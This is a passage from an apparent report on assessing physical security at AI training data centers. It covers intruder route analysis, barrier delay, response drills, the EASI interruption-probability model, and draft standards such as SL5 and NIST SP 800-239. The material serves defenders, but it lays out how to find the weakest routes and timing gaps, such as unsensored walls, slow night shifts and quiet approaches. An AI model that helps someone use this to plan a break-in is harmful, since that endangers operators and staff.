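2. List the routes to each asset. The assessor divides the site into areas, from the public road to the asset, and notes every way of getting from one area into the next. Rodriguez's list includes gates, doors, windows, loading docks, emergency exits, ducts and tunnels, as well as plain walls and roofs.
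3. Record every barrier and sensor on each route, and when each sensor raises the alarm. *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), an older edition of the DoD criteria, pairs the inner door in its example break-in with a door contact, which normally gives the alarm only after the door's delay is over.
4. Give each barrier a delay value and write down where the value came from. The entry should also describe the attackers, since NPSA advises defining a barrier by how long it resists a given number of people with given skills and tools.
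5. Add up the delay that remains after the first alarm on each route, and find the route with the least.

A site can easily have hundreds of routes. Rodriguez keeps the diagram manageable by merging elements that separate the same two areas and have the same delay and detection, so twelve identical hall doors become one element. The assessor can also drop a layer that gives little protection, such as an ordinary fence, and treat the ground on both sides of it as one area. An analysis of theft may have to cover the way out too, which squares the number of routes, so twenty ways in make 400 combinations of entry and exit. Sandia National Laboratories developed PathTrace, a program that finds the quickest and most vulnerable routes.

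Some routes skip an area. If a hall shares a wall with the loading bay, an intruder in the bay could break through it and bypass the corridor and the hall door. Rodriguez calls this a "jump" and adds it to the diagram as a separate route. An assessor who only walks through the doors can easily miss such a wall, so the survey should start from the floor plans.

In the illustrative survey below, a construction area borders a finished hall. The total includes the three minutes the intruder needs at the target.

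| Route | Barriers and delay values | Source of the values | First alarm | Total time | Delay left after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the road, by the front door | Fence 0:10, open ground 1:00, front door 3:00, hall door 3:00 | Estimate, timed run, two test certificates | Fence sensor, once the intruder is over | 10:10 | 10:00 |
| From the construction area, by the side door | Side door 5:00, hall door 3:00 | Two test certificates | Contact switch, when the side door opens | 11:00 | 6:00 |
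| From the construction area, through the hall's outer wall | Wall 10:00 | Published table for this type of wall | Motion sensor inside the hall | 13:00 | 3:00 |

The route through the wall takes the intruder longest but leaves the responders the least time. An assessor who ranked the routes by total time would call it the safest of the three. A sensor that detects the first blow on the wall would raise the delay remaining after detection on that route from 3 minutes to 13, making the side door the weakest route. NPSA likewise recommends putting intrusion detection on the outer fabric of a building and as much delay as possible between the fabric and the asset.

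The source column matters because the values differ in quality. Parrilla explains in a presentation on the IAEA's website that assumptions about a security system start as standard or default values, and that determining its true performance depends heavily on test data. The IAEA recommends keeping test results in a data library so that an operator can later justify each number in the analysis.

### Which parts of a building have a tested time

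Doors, gates and fences are made in factories, so a manufacturer can send a specimen to a laboratory and a buyer can choose a rated model. Builders usually make duct and pipe openings on site to suit the cooling design, and these openings rarely come with a test certificate, partly because owners do not order tested products for them. BRE Global also accepts screens for voids for testing under LPS 1175, along with roofing systems, roof lights, access covers and cabinets.

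The table describes common practice, and a particular site may differ.

| Part of the site | Evidence an assessor can usually find | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Doors, gates, fences | Test certificate | The tested side faces the intruder, and any window or louver belongs to the tested design |
| Cages and partitions | Test certificate, if the owner ordered a rated system | Joints with the floor, ceiling and neighboring walls |
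| Concrete and masonry walls | Published delay tables | Thickness and reinforcement as built |
| Roofs | Construction drawings | Hatches, roof lights and vents |
| Ducts and cooling openings | Dimensions | A fixed grille or cage wherever a person would fit |
| Cable chambers | Utility drawings | A locked, monitored cover, and where the duct leads |
| Server racks | Specification of the lock | Whether a laboratory tested the whole cabinet |

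DoD's *Design to Resist Forced Entry* (2026), a non-binding supplement to the US criteria, includes charts of delay times for reinforced masonry and concrete walls, and sections on roofs, floors and utility openings. For cooling systems, NPSA expects data centers to need grilles or cages on any vent, duct or wastewater pipe that a person could get through.

If an opening has no delay figure, the assessor has to choose one. Entering zero is cautious, but the owner may then spend money on a roof that was already strong. Guessing too high can hide the weakest route. The operator can also have a sample tested away from the live hall. The IAEA recommends installing the component in a realistic setting and timing its defeat with the tools the site expects attackers to have, and suggests that operators could bring in specialists.

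When barriers stand one behind another, their delay times add up. A single boundary, however, holds only as long as its weakest part. If a hall has a ten-minute door in a partition that would hold for one minute, the survey should credit the boundary with one minute. The door's certificate is still accurate, but an intruder can go through the partition instead. Installing a 20-minute door would not increase the delay, while rebuilding the partition to hold for five minutes would add four minutes to the route.

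The survey also needs to check each route for sensors. A door with a sensor and a partition without one should be listed as separate routes, even if both would delay an intruder for ten minutes. The survey should include the floor and ceiling too, and DoD's layout guidance includes a "six-sided approach". Mission Critical recommends slab-to-slab walls for data halls and plant rooms, with motion detection for ceilings and raised floors.

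Fire codes generally require that people inside can open an exit without a key, so the door's outside face has to provide the delay against intruders. Any extra gate across an escape route also has to open freely for people leaving. Mission Critical recommends an alarm on every fire exit and no handle on the outside.

The assessor should also compare the exit's certificate with how the door is normally locked. BRE Global distinguishes a door with every bolt and lock engaged from one held only by its automatic bolts and any locks the last person through could operate. A fire exit may be in the second state most of the time, and a rating earned in the first doesn't necessarily apply to the second.

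An evacuation changes the survey again, because the site has to bypass some of its normal controls to get people out quickly. The IAEA warns that insiders could use an evacuation to remove material. In its sample test, guards direct everyone to a gathering point and check them there, while someone playing an insider tries to leave. The testers also hide a dummy item along the evacuation route for the guards to find. A training site could run the same test with a portable drive.

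### What a large AI campus adds

The DoD example has one building behind one fence. A campus for frontier training may have several halls, at different distances from the fence and from the guards. Rodriguez's diagrams use an average or minimum distance, which is reasonable at a compact site. But on a campus, an intruder running at the speed in the DoD example would take about 33 seconds to reach a hall 100 meters from the fence and about five and a half minutes to reach one 1,000 meters away. The assessor should survey each hall separately, or use the shortest distance for the intruder and the longest for the responders.

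Each outdoor plant yard needs its own diagram. ProtectUK, a British police advice service, notes that designers often concentrate on facades, doors and windows, although building services need adequate protection just as much. Mission Critical recommends surrounding outdoor plant yards with bollards and with concrete walls topped with fencing or barbed wire.

On a campus built in phases, crews may be building one hall while the operator trains a model in the next. Fences move and walls have temporary openings during construction, so a survey is valid only for the phase in which it was done. The assessor should treat the construction area as public ground unless it has its own controlled boundary.

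Construction can also affect detection. The IAEA notes that authorized people can set off alarms by accident, and that a high rate of nuisance alarms might make operators less attentive. Operators who get twenty nuisance alarms a day from one fence may take longer to check the next one, or may switch the sensor off. If the fence sensor in the first row of the survey were off, and the front door had only a contact switch, the delay left after detection on that route would fall from ten minutes to six.

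Contractors with badges start inside the fence, so the survey needs to include routes that begin in the areas they may enter. Their work can also create new routes, for example when they cut an opening for a pipe. The IAEA recommends reviewing every change to equipment or procedures to confirm that it works as designed. An operator could apply this by closing a work order only after someone has inspected the sealed opening.

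**Remote sites.** A campus far from a town may wait a long time for police. Sandia National Laboratories lists four factors to consider for off-site responders at a nuclear plant: how close they are, which roads they would use, whether they are available, and how well they know the site. The plant needs enough delay after detection for them to arrive. A remote campus can add barriers or station its own responders on site, and it should plan for the closure of its only access road.

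A developer that rents space may have trouble getting the information for such a survey. NPSA advises data center owners to give customers the security details under a non-disclosure agreement during tendering. That is a good time to ask for floor plans and test certificates, because the developer can still choose another site.

### The parts of response time

According to the IAEA, response time should include assessing the alarm, communicating the result, dispatching the responders and traveling to the scene. Its sample test ends only when the responders are in an effective position with their equipment, so it adds a fifth part, deployment. The table gives illustrative times for guards who drive to a hall 1,200 meters away.

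| Part | What happens | Time | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | The control room checks the alarm on camera | 0:45 | Alarm log and screen recording |
| Communication | The operator tells the guards where to go | 0:20 | Radio recording |
| Dispatch | The guards collect their equipment and set off | 0:40 | Stopwatch at the guard post |
| Travel | They drive to the building at 30 km/h | 2:25 | Stopwatch, with gates closed as usual |
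| Deployment | They go through the building and take up positions | 0:50 | Stopwatch at the hall |

The total is five minutes. In the example survey, these guards would arrive with a minute to spare on the side-door route and two minutes late on the route through the wall.

*Performance Testing* (2010), another chapter from the Sandia course, describes a time-motion study that times responders from their post to their assigned position, including putting on equipment and getting through gates and doors. For the guards in the table, this time would be 3 minutes 55 seconds, excluding the 65 seconds of assessment and communication.

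Several of these parts can be shortened without hiring more guards. A camera that automatically turns to the sensor that raised the alarm saves assessment time, and a guard badge that opens every door on the way saves deployment time. The IAEA's sample communications test, used to find places where radios don't work, is worth running inside a large building full of metal racks.

### Guards and police

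The response clock should run until people who can stop the intruder are in position. Some guards have instructions to observe and report. They can check an alarm, open the gate for the police and describe where the intruder is, but their arrival doesn't end the response time. Whether guards may intervene depends on local law, their licenses, their contract and the written orders for their post. The assessor should read those orders and ask the guards what they would do.

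The number of responders also matters. The IAEA's factors for judging a response force include enough people, suitable equipment, training and communications. A single guard with permission to intervene is unlikely to stop a group like the three to five men at King's Cross.

*Performance Testing* reports that most countries with nuclear facilities have guards on site but use an outside agency as the main response to an attack. US facilities that hold the more sensitive categories of nuclear material have their own response forces. The same principles of evaluation apply to both arrangements, so a data center that depends on the police needs to measure how long they take to respond.

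Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, an opinion article from October 2026, argues that operators can't assume local police are ready to respond. Dispatchers send whoever is available, and the agency that responds first may have only a handful of officers. A company's emergency plan doesn't show whether those officers have the training, equipment or information they need. The article recommends deciding in advance who can authorize emergency access and who makes decisions after hours, and says operators should help pay for preparation through joint training or equipment. It also suggests that authorized drones could help staff assess an alarm at a large site.

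The author has spent decades in policing and national security, but the article includes no response times or survey of police forces. It makes a good case for checking the local force but doesn't show how any particular force would perform.

A police force's published average response time is a weak substitute for a local check. It may cover a whole city or county, and it may be measured from when a call comes in or only from when a car sets off. An operator should ask the dispatch center for response times to past urgent calls near the site, sorted by hour of the day. The operator then has to add the time its own control room takes to assess the alarm and place the call, and the time officers need to get from the gate to the hall. A dispatcher may give an unconfirmed alarm a lower priority, so confirming it quickly on camera can bring the police sooner.

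### Checking the times with drills

A simple calculation should come before the drills. If it shows that responders can't arrive in time, the IAEA notes, detailed simulations or exercises may be unnecessary. *Selection Optimization of Testing Analysis* (Shull, 2021) gives priority to testing at the critical detection point, the last point on a route where an alarm still leaves responders enough time. A training module from the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) finds this point by adding up the times of the intruder's steps, working backwards from the last one, until the total reaches the response time.

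With a five-minute response, the contact switch on the side door in the example survey is the last sensor on its route that detects an intruder in time, so the assessor should test it before any sensor deeper inside. Shull adds that the critical point is likely to move once test results come in. For example, if a drill shows that the response takes six and a half minutes, the contact switch detects the intruder too late.

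In the IAEA's sample plan for testing response time, evaluators with stopwatches wait at the positions responders should reach. The alarm station announces an alarm. To pass, each responder must arrive in time with all the required equipment. The evaluators run the test ten times so that different people take part.

*Performance Testing* also describes alarm tests that responders aren't told about in advance. A few trusted people at the facility know about the test and look after safety. The IAEA asks for strict controls on these tests because responders who believe an intrusion is real could hurt someone.

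Mike Chapman, sheriff of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has a large concentration of data centers, tells Police1 that agencies should test emergency access, check whether dispatch can reach the right person at 2 a.m., and find out how they would communicate if normal systems failed. He says a meeting is a beginning but "not proof of readiness." Such an exercise can also measure how long officers wait at the gate while someone looks for a person authorized to admit them.

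Testers can run all of these tests without damaging a door. In a full exercise, the IAEA allows them to simulate the barriers' delay while they measure alarm assessment, travel and response in practice. For example, a controller can hold the person playing the intruder at the side door for the rated five minutes.

The IAEA recommends testing at different times of the day and night and in different conditions, using regularly scheduled responders who don't know the scenario. It also recommends testing all protection equipment at least once a year, and more often where past results suggest a problem. A campus under construction should also repeat its drills whenever a road, gate or fence moves, because the route responders drove to the hall in the last drill may no longer be open.

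Survey values can go out of date when the site changes. A new guard contractor may put its people in a different building, or a stack of construction material may block a camera that used to confirm alarms in seconds. Dating every value makes the old ones easier to notice. Mission Critical recommends a yearly security audit, with shorter checks each quarter or when staff change, and those would be convenient times to update the survey.

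An average response time can hide slow nights. Suppose guards arrive in four minutes on nine nights and in 14 minutes on the tenth, because only one is on shift. The average is five minutes, but an intruder on the tenth night would have nine minutes more than that. *Performance Testing* recommends a large number of runs to support the average, and the operator should report the slowest runs beside it.

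A small number of drills also provides only limited evidence of reliability. If responders meet the time limit in all ten of the IAEA's sample runs, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that they would meet it at least 74% of the time, assuming that the runs are independent and conditions stay the same. The IAEA gives the example of a sensor that should detect at least 85% of intrusions, also at 95% confidence. Showing this would take 19 tests with no misses.

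Staged drills produce response times that are too short. Guards who know that a drill starts at ten o'clock will be dressed and near their vehicle, and somebody may have left the inner gate open for them. In the IAEA's sample response test, the operator says in every announcement that it is a test. This is sensible around armed people, but it means the evaluators measure how fast responders move when they already know the event isn't real. Unannounced tests help show how much this knowledge shortens response times.

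Repeating a failed drill until the guards pass has a similar effect. *Performance Testing* lets a supervisor ask for another run after a failure, but it also requires the testers to record every failure and send it for analysis. The survey should keep the time from the first run, because guards get no second attempt in a real intrusion. Outside testers have less reason to be lenient, and the IAEA suggests that a team from the police or military could play the intruders. Using the same team at several sites also makes the results easier to compare.

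Chapman wants each gap assigned to someone, with a deadline for correcting it. The assessor can then repeat the drill that exposed the gap, at the same hour and with the same gates locked.

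## Calculating whether responders arrive in time

A survey and a few drills give an assessor the delay of each barrier on a route, a response time, and some idea of how much these vary from one attempt to the next. The simplest calculation ignores the variation:

time margin = delay remaining after detection − response time

If an intruder needs another 450 seconds and the responders need 300, the margin is +150 seconds. But both times vary. A practiced crew might finish in 380 seconds on a night when the responders take 400, and the responders would then arrive 20 seconds late. The probability of interruption takes this variation into account.

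### Sandia's EASI model

Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, introduced the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, a formula simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator. For a route with one sensor, it is:

P(I) = P(D) × P(C) × Φ((T − R) / √(V + W))

- P(I) is the probability of interruption.
- P(D) is the probability of detection. It includes the chance that the person assessing the alarm recognizes it as real.
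- P(C) is the probability that the message gets through to the responders.
- T is the mean delay remaining after detection, and R is the mean response time. T − R is therefore the time margin.
- V is the variance of the remaining delay, and W is the variance of the response time. A variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the mean.
- Φ (phi) is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the bell curve. It turns any number into a probability: Φ(0) is 0.50, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(−1) is about 0.16.

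Bennett and Sasser (1978) derive the formula in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*. Responders can interrupt the intruder only if an alarm reaches them, which happens with probability P(D) × P(C). They must also arrive before the intruder finishes, so the remaining delay must exceed the response time. If the two times are independent and normally distributed, the remaining delay minus the response time is also normal, with mean T − R and variance V + W. Φ then gives the probability that this difference is positive. *EASI Model*, an appendix to the textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, also starts from P(D) and P(C).

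The time spent on assessment and communication belongs in R, while P(D) and P(C) cover only the chance that these steps fail altogether.

### A worked site

The following site is invented. A sensor on the fence raises the alarm as the intruder gets over, and the table lists the remaining delays. Each standard deviation is 30% of the mean. *Path Analysis* (2011), an exercise from a Sandia course, uses about the same proportion, for example 124 seconds ± 37 for a run across open ground.

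| Step after the alarm | Mean delay (s) | Standard deviation (s) | Variance (s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the yard | 60 | 18 | 324 |
| Breach the building door | 90 | 27 | 729 |
| Breach the hall door | 120 | 36 | 1,296 |
| Breach the cage | 60 | 18 | 324 |
| Work at the target | 120 | 36 | 1,296 |
| Total | 450 | 63 | 3,969 |

The standard deviation of the total is the square root of the summed variances, or 63 seconds. Adding the standard deviations would give 135 seconds, which is too high because an intruder who is slow at one door may be quick at the next.

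Suppose on-site responders need 300 seconds, with a standard deviation of 90 and so a variance of 8,100. The two variances add up to 12,069, whose square root is about 110. Dividing the margin of 150 seconds by 110 gives 1.37, and Φ(1.37) is about 0.91. Multiplying this by the probabilities of detection (0.9) and communication (0.95) gives a probability of interruption of 0.78.

The table compares this with three other versions of the site. In the last one, the fence has no sensor, so the first alarm comes from a door sensor, also 90% reliable, when the building door gives way.

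| Version | Delay left (s) | Response (s) | Margin (s) | Φ | Probability of interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police respond | 450 | 780 | −330 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| On-site responders | 450 | 300 | +150 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Police respond, both doors hold for 300 s | 840 | 780 | +60 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| On-site responders, no fence alarm | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Bennett and Sasser's calculators had no key for Φ, so their programs used a simpler curve that closely resembles it. For this site, the substitute changes the results by less than half a percentage point.

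### What changes the odds

All four versions could pass the same feature checklist, since each can have a fence, perimeter cameras, card readers, a cage and guards on every shift.

The version with thicker doors has a positive margin but only even odds that responders arrive in time. This is partly because the police response time has a standard deviation of 234 seconds, almost four times the margin. Also, the probability that an intrusion leads to an alarm that reaches the responders is only 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so about one intrusion in seven never does. A second sensor can make up for this, but a longer door delay can't. With on-site responders, adding the door sensor to the fence sensor raises the probability of arriving in time from 0.78 to 0.84 under Bennett and Sasser's formula for several sensors.

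A calculation with fixed times hides these even odds. John Matter describes one such method, VEASI (the "very-simplified" version of EASI), in a 2007 Sandia course chapter in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*. It adds up the chances of detection as far as the critical detection point and ignores variation in the times. For the four versions, in the order of the table, it would give 0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0. The thick doors score the same as the on-site responders, and one more second of delay would raise the last version from 0 to 0.9. VEASI is meant to use a response time the site can rely on, not an average. If the assessor enters 1,014 seconds for the police, one standard deviation above their mean, the version with thick doors also drops to 0. Interpreting a fixed-time result therefore requires knowing how often responders meet the time it assumes.

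Adding door delay also raises the probability of interruption less than cutting response time by the same amount. If each door at the site that relies on the police held for 345 seconds, the margin would be +150 seconds, the same as with on-site responders, but the probability of interruption would be only 0.60. To reach 0.78, each door would have to hold for about 485 seconds. That is nearly 13 minutes of added delay in total, to match the effect of a response eight minutes faster. Much of the difference comes from the assumption that a longer response also varies more. If the police took exactly 780 seconds every time, doors that held for about 390 seconds would be enough.

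A sensor's position can matter more than its quality. In an example from Bennett and Sasser, a saboteur crosses open ground watched by a camera that detects 30% of intruders, then passes two locked doors with sensors that detect 97%. Responders take four minutes to arrive, but the saboteur needs only 3.6 minutes to finish after tripping the outer door's sensor. The door sensors therefore usually raise the alarm too late, and the probability of interruption is only 0.35. Improving the camera's detection rate to 80% raises that probability to 0.75. Halving the response time with the original camera raises it to 0.91, because responders can then arrive in time after the outer door's alarm.

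Upgrades also have diminishing returns. In the *Path Analysis* exercise, cutting the response time from 146 to 90 seconds raises the probability from 0.54 to 0.88, and adding two minutes of delay at the target raises it to 0.99. If a vibration sensor is then added to the inner fence, the rounded figure stays at 0.99. An owner can test each upgrade in the formula before paying for it.

### How far to trust the probabilities

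EASI assumes that task times are independent, but a skilled crew with good tools is likely to be fast at every door. If the five delays in the worked example were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation of their total would be 135 seconds instead of 63, and the result for on-site responders would fall from 0.78 to 0.70.

The delay and the response can also depend on each other. Heavy snow may slow both the intruder and the police, while a decoy alarm at the far end of the campus slows only the responders. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a paper on cyber defense, models a similar race between an attack and its detection and repair. If the two times are not independent, the defender has to calculate the chance that the attack takes longer than the defense, given how long the defense took. For a building, this would require records of both times under the same conditions, and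 few sites have had enough real break-ins to provide them.

Alarms can fail together too. In Bennett and Sasser's formula for several sensors, each alarm has an independent chance of reaching the responders. A later Sandia report, *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (Rivera, Robinson and colleagues, 2013), uses a version of EASI in which no later alarm can reach them if the message fails after the first detection. For the worked site with two sensors and on-site responders, the first formula gives 0.84 and the second gives 0.82. The lower figure is safer if a dead radio or a jammer would block both messages.

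Using a normal distribution rather than a lognormal one makes little difference here. Rivera and colleagues object that the normal distribution allows an intruder to finish a task in less than zero time, but with a standard deviation of 30% this happens less than once in 2,000 tries. They use a lognormal distribution, which excludes negative times and has a longer tail of slow ones. On the worked site, using lognormal distributions for the total delay and the response gives 0.05, 0.78, 0.53 and 0.45, all within about three percentage points of the results from normal distributions.

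Other distributions can change the result more. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives an example in which the attack takes 50 seconds on average and detection takes 10, both exponentially distributed, so many times are short and a few are very long. Repair always takes 30 seconds. The defender has an average margin of 10 seconds but stops only 46% of attacks. Under EASI's normal distributions, a positive average margin would give the defender better than even odds of stopping an attack, provided detection and communication were perfect.

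When the inputs are uncertain, analysts usually calculate a range. If drills suggest that on-site responders take between four and six and a half minutes on average, the probability of interruption is between 0.84 and 0.58. An owner who needs at least 0.75 then has reason to test the response time further before ordering new doors.

Choosing the most pessimistic value for every step can make the range misleading. On the worked site, subtracting one standard deviation from each of the five delays leaves a total of 315 seconds. If the delays are independent, an intruder would finish that quickly less than 2% of the time. Rivera and colleagues also point out that splitting a task into smaller steps and using a cautious value for each can shorten the calculated timeline even though the wall is unchanged.

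One study compared its own Bayesian method with the traditional one, using real measurements for seven barriers that together required 28 tasks. Some tasks had twelve test runs and others only one. The traditional method added up the average times and then subtracted or added 50%, which gave a total of 1,614 to 4,841 seconds. The Bayesian method started from an initial estimate for each task and updated it with the test results, which gave a 95% range of 2,295 to 14,311 seconds.

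The lower end of each range matters most to a designer. On these data, the traditional minimum was more than 11 minutes shorter than the Bayesian one, enough to lead an owner to pay for barriers the site may not need. The very high upper end mainly reflects the lack of data, and a design should not rely on an intruder taking four hours.

A range doesn't correct for unsuitable data, however. Rivera and colleagues report that old test records seldom show how skilled the testers were. Testers also get faster when they repeat a task, whereas an intruder usually has one attempt at the real door. A range based on such records may describe different attackers from the ones the owner is worried about.

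### The intruder's choice of route and moment

EASI covers one route at a time, so a good result for the front door doesn't apply to the loading bay. The standard approach is to judge the site by its worst route, and Matter defines the effectiveness of the whole system as that of its weakest route. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption v. 2.1* is a software training tool that finds the routes with the lowest probability of interruption in a diagram of the site.

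This works only for routes that someone has drawn, so an unlisted duct won't appear in the results. Rivera and colleagues describe search programs that also use fixed times. They consider the programs' ranking reasonable for routes of similar length but advise considerable skepticism about the probabilities until someone has studied the worst routes in more detail. An assessor could use such a program to pick five or ten routes and then run the full EASI calculation on each.

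Intruders may also move quietly at first, then switch to speed and force once an alarm would come too late for responders to interrupt them. If a careful climber has only a 50% chance of setting off the fence sensor, the probability of interruption with on-site responders falls from 0.78 to 0.43. The sensor may still pass every ordinary test at 90%, so its P(D) should come from tests in which people try not to set it off.

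The intruder also chooses when to attack. The guards who take four minutes on nine nights and 14 on the tenth have the same average response time as the on-site responders in the worked site. Their probability of interruption is about 0.85 on a normal night and practically zero on the tenth. The average over all ten nights, 0.77, looks satisfactory, but someone who has watched the gatehouse will come on the tenth. Calculating the probability separately for nights, weekends, shift changes and construction phases would reveal this, and the owner can then compare the lowest result with the requirement.

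A result of 0.78 means that responders would interrupt 78 out of 100 intrusions of the kind described. It is not a 78% chance of avoiding a loss, and it excludes attacks from a distance and intruders who enter with a valid badge. Even worst-case calculations don't predict which attack will happen, or whether there will be one.

### From arrival to stopping the intruder

Bennett and Sasser assume that the responders can at least hold up the intruder until reinforcements arrive. EASI doesn't test this assumption, and a lone guard may not be able to hold up a group.

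Nuclear security analysts therefore also estimate the probability of neutralization, the chance that responders who interrupt the intruders also stop them, by arresting them, driving them off or using force. They multiply this by the probability of interruption to get the effectiveness of the system. Suppose, for illustration, that the on-site guards could stop 60% of the groups they interrupt, and the police 95%. Effectiveness would then be 0.78 × 0.60, or 0.47, with on-site guards and 0.50 × 0.95, or 0.48, with police and thicker doors, so the on-site guards would no longer have an advantage.

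Reliable figures for neutralization are hard to get. *Assessment of Physical Security Modeling and Simulation in the Vulnerability Assessment Process* (Byrum, Pickrell and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US Department of Energy once used a simple mathematical model of a battle, but its staff concluded after several years that the model was too crude. The department moved on to detailed combat simulations. Multiplying a figure from a path model by a separate estimate of neutralization can mislead if the two refer to different attacks. Slides accompanying Matter's chapter call the course's shortcut for deriving effectiveness from a path model "now-discredited". Analysts would normally develop the path into a detailed scenario and simulate it.

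The other common reply is to run exercises in which people play the intruders. Byrum and colleagues write that these exercises are often the only way to find human weaknesses such as poor training or fatigue, which are difficult to model. At a data center, an exercise might show that the guards reach the hall in time, which the formula would count as a success, but then wait outside because nobody has told them whether they may go in.

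Advance notice makes responders too fast in staged drills, and Byrum and colleagues mention timeouts as another artificial feature of exercises. An exercise is also expensive and usually covers a single scenario, whereas a simulation can repeat the same attack hundreds of times. But the simulation depends on measured barrier and response times, and Byrum and colleagues advise using a manufacturer's figures as a starting point for tests, not as the only source. An owner who can afford only a few exercises would do best to run them on the routes where the calculated probability of responders arriving in time is lowest, then enter the measured times in the formula.

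## Writing delay and response requirements into a standard or contract

An owner can measure delay and response voluntarily, but a customer or regulator can rely on the results only if a standard or contract requires the owner to produce them. The closest existing text for AI sites is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart and colleagues. It sets response times in minutes but doesn't specify how long the barriers must hold.

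### The SL5 draft's five and fifteen minutes

The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The group aims to let AI developers protect their models against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029, and switch that protection on within six months of deciding to. Security engineers from AI developers and data center companies took part in the work. Version 0.1, from March 2026, focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as building facilities and procuring hardware.

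Most of the draft is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53. For each control, it reprints NIST's text and adds guidance, values for the blanks, or both. Its additions to the PE family include interlocked vestibules at every entrance and exit of the protected rooms, and a rule that two authorized people be present at all times. It adds nothing to PE-3(7), on barriers, or to PE-6(2), on automated response. The overlay is only partial, so additions to those two controls may still come. The complete version will build on the US Department of Defense's Impact Level 6, a set of requirements for cloud systems that hold secret data. But a wall is hard to strengthen once the racks are running, so barrier delay would fit well in a version devoted to measures with long lead times.

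The overlay does not include the requirements for the building because SP 800-53 has no direct equivalent. These requirements draw on Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, the US rules for rooms where staff handle sensitive intelligence. The SL5 draft calls protected rooms Red Zones. Their walls, floor and ceiling must form an enclosure without gaps, and windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. Sensors must cover every entry point, with motion detection inside.

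The draft takes two alarm response times from the intelligence rules:

- **Open storage:** five minutes, if protected material is accessible outside containers.
- **Closed storage:** fifteen minutes, if staff lock the material in government-approved containers whenever the room is unoccupied.

Neither the facility section nor the additions to the PE family gives a barrier delay to go with these times. "Continuous" describes the shape of the enclosure, not its strength. Some approved containers have a forced-entry rating under the US federal specification. The rating is ten minutes for Class 5, but Class 6 containers have none, and the facility section doesn't name a class.

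Responders can therefore meet the five-minute limit and still arrive too late. At the example site in the previous section, an intruder who has just broken through the hall door needs three more minutes, so responders who take the full five minutes would be two minutes late. The draft calls for layers around the Red Zone, such as fences and controlled areas, that make earlier detection more likely, but it doesn't require the alarm to come early enough for a five-minute response to succeed.

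The draft doesn't say which category applies to a running server hall, but by inference it looks like open storage, with a five-minute response. The processors need the weights in memory while they work, so nobody can lock the weights in a container at the end of a shift. An ordinary rack isn't an approved container either. The draft requires shielded racks for the most sensitive systems, but the specification it cites covers radio signals, not forced entry. The draft also requires staff to use encrypted physical media for transfers too large for the permitted connection, and they could lock those drives in an approved container. One building might therefore have a five-minute limit for its hall and a fifteen-minute limit for its drive store.

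The response times apply to Red Zones, so transformers and cooling plant may have no response time limit. How much of ICD 705 a site must follow depends on whether its owner worries only about theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage. The draft lists the isolation of shared power and cooling as an open question.

Who should decide whether a site complies is also an open question. Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the facility, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. A security officer may know the building better than any outsider, but works for a company that loses money every day the data hall is not operating. An outside tester would reduce that conflict of interest without requiring a government program.

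According to *About* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the draft's web edition dates from March 2026 and was updated on June 4, but it is still numbered 0.1. Its facility section, the SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, has the same two response times and no barrier delay. Both pages come from a copy on a private host, so anyone citing the June wording should confirm it with the Task Force.

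### A federal call for standards and a draft about computers

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers, led by the Department of Defense, the intelligence community, the National Security Council and NIST. The passage is about data centers for the military and intelligence agencies, so the standards might never bind a commercial training site, though a developer that wants government work would have good reason to follow them.

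NIST's first published step is the draft SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, from July 2026. In it, Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centers with scientific supercomputers and analyze threats to the computers, networks and stored data. They write that AI data center security lacks established standards, guidelines and best practices of its own.

The draft doesn't fill that gap for physical security, because it sets no resistance or response times. It puts the site perimeter, the building and the physical infrastructure out of scope, along with personnel, the supply chain and the systems that control power and cooling. A "correlative initiative" will cover them, but the draft gives no date or title for it. The draft mentions physical matters only in passing, such as tampering with shared infrastructure.

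The NIST draft limits its scope to the "AI data center computing environment" but then uses that term and "AI data center" interchangeably. This could mislead a buyer, because an operator could later claim to follow NIST's guidance on AI data center security even if no one had assessed the facility's doors or other physical barriers. A contract that cites the final publication should therefore say that the publication covers only the computing environment.

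The comment period closed on September 25, 2026. By early October NIST did not appear to have published the comments or a revised draft, so it is too early to know whether anyone asked for physical requirements. The NIST center that worked on the draft has changed its name since July, and the new name may help readers search for the companion document. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

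The final text will be voluntary for private companies, but voluntary NIST texts tend to be widely adopted. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a legal alert, notes that federal contractors already have to implement SP 800-53 under procurement rules and FedRAMP. A resistance time in a NIST document could become a requirement for operators in the same way. If the document omits one and buyers assume that it covers everything that matters, their contracts could omit it too.

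### How the power grid's standard handles delay

CIP-014, *Physical Security*, a binding standard for North American electricity companies, already mentions both delay and response. The US energy regulator ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write it after gunmen damaged transformers at a California substation in 2013. The standard applies to transmission stations whose loss could destabilize the wider grid, and to their control centers.

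The owner first assesses which stations are that critical, and an outside party verifies the result. The owner then evaluates how someone might attack each critical station and writes a security plan, with measures that together deter, detect, delay, assess, communicate and respond to the threats found. The plan must also cover coordination with the police and a timetable for improvements. An outside party then reviews the threat evaluation and the plan. Reviewers can qualify through experience in law enforcement, the military or government, or by having a certified physical security professional on the team. If the owner rejects a recommendation, it must document why.

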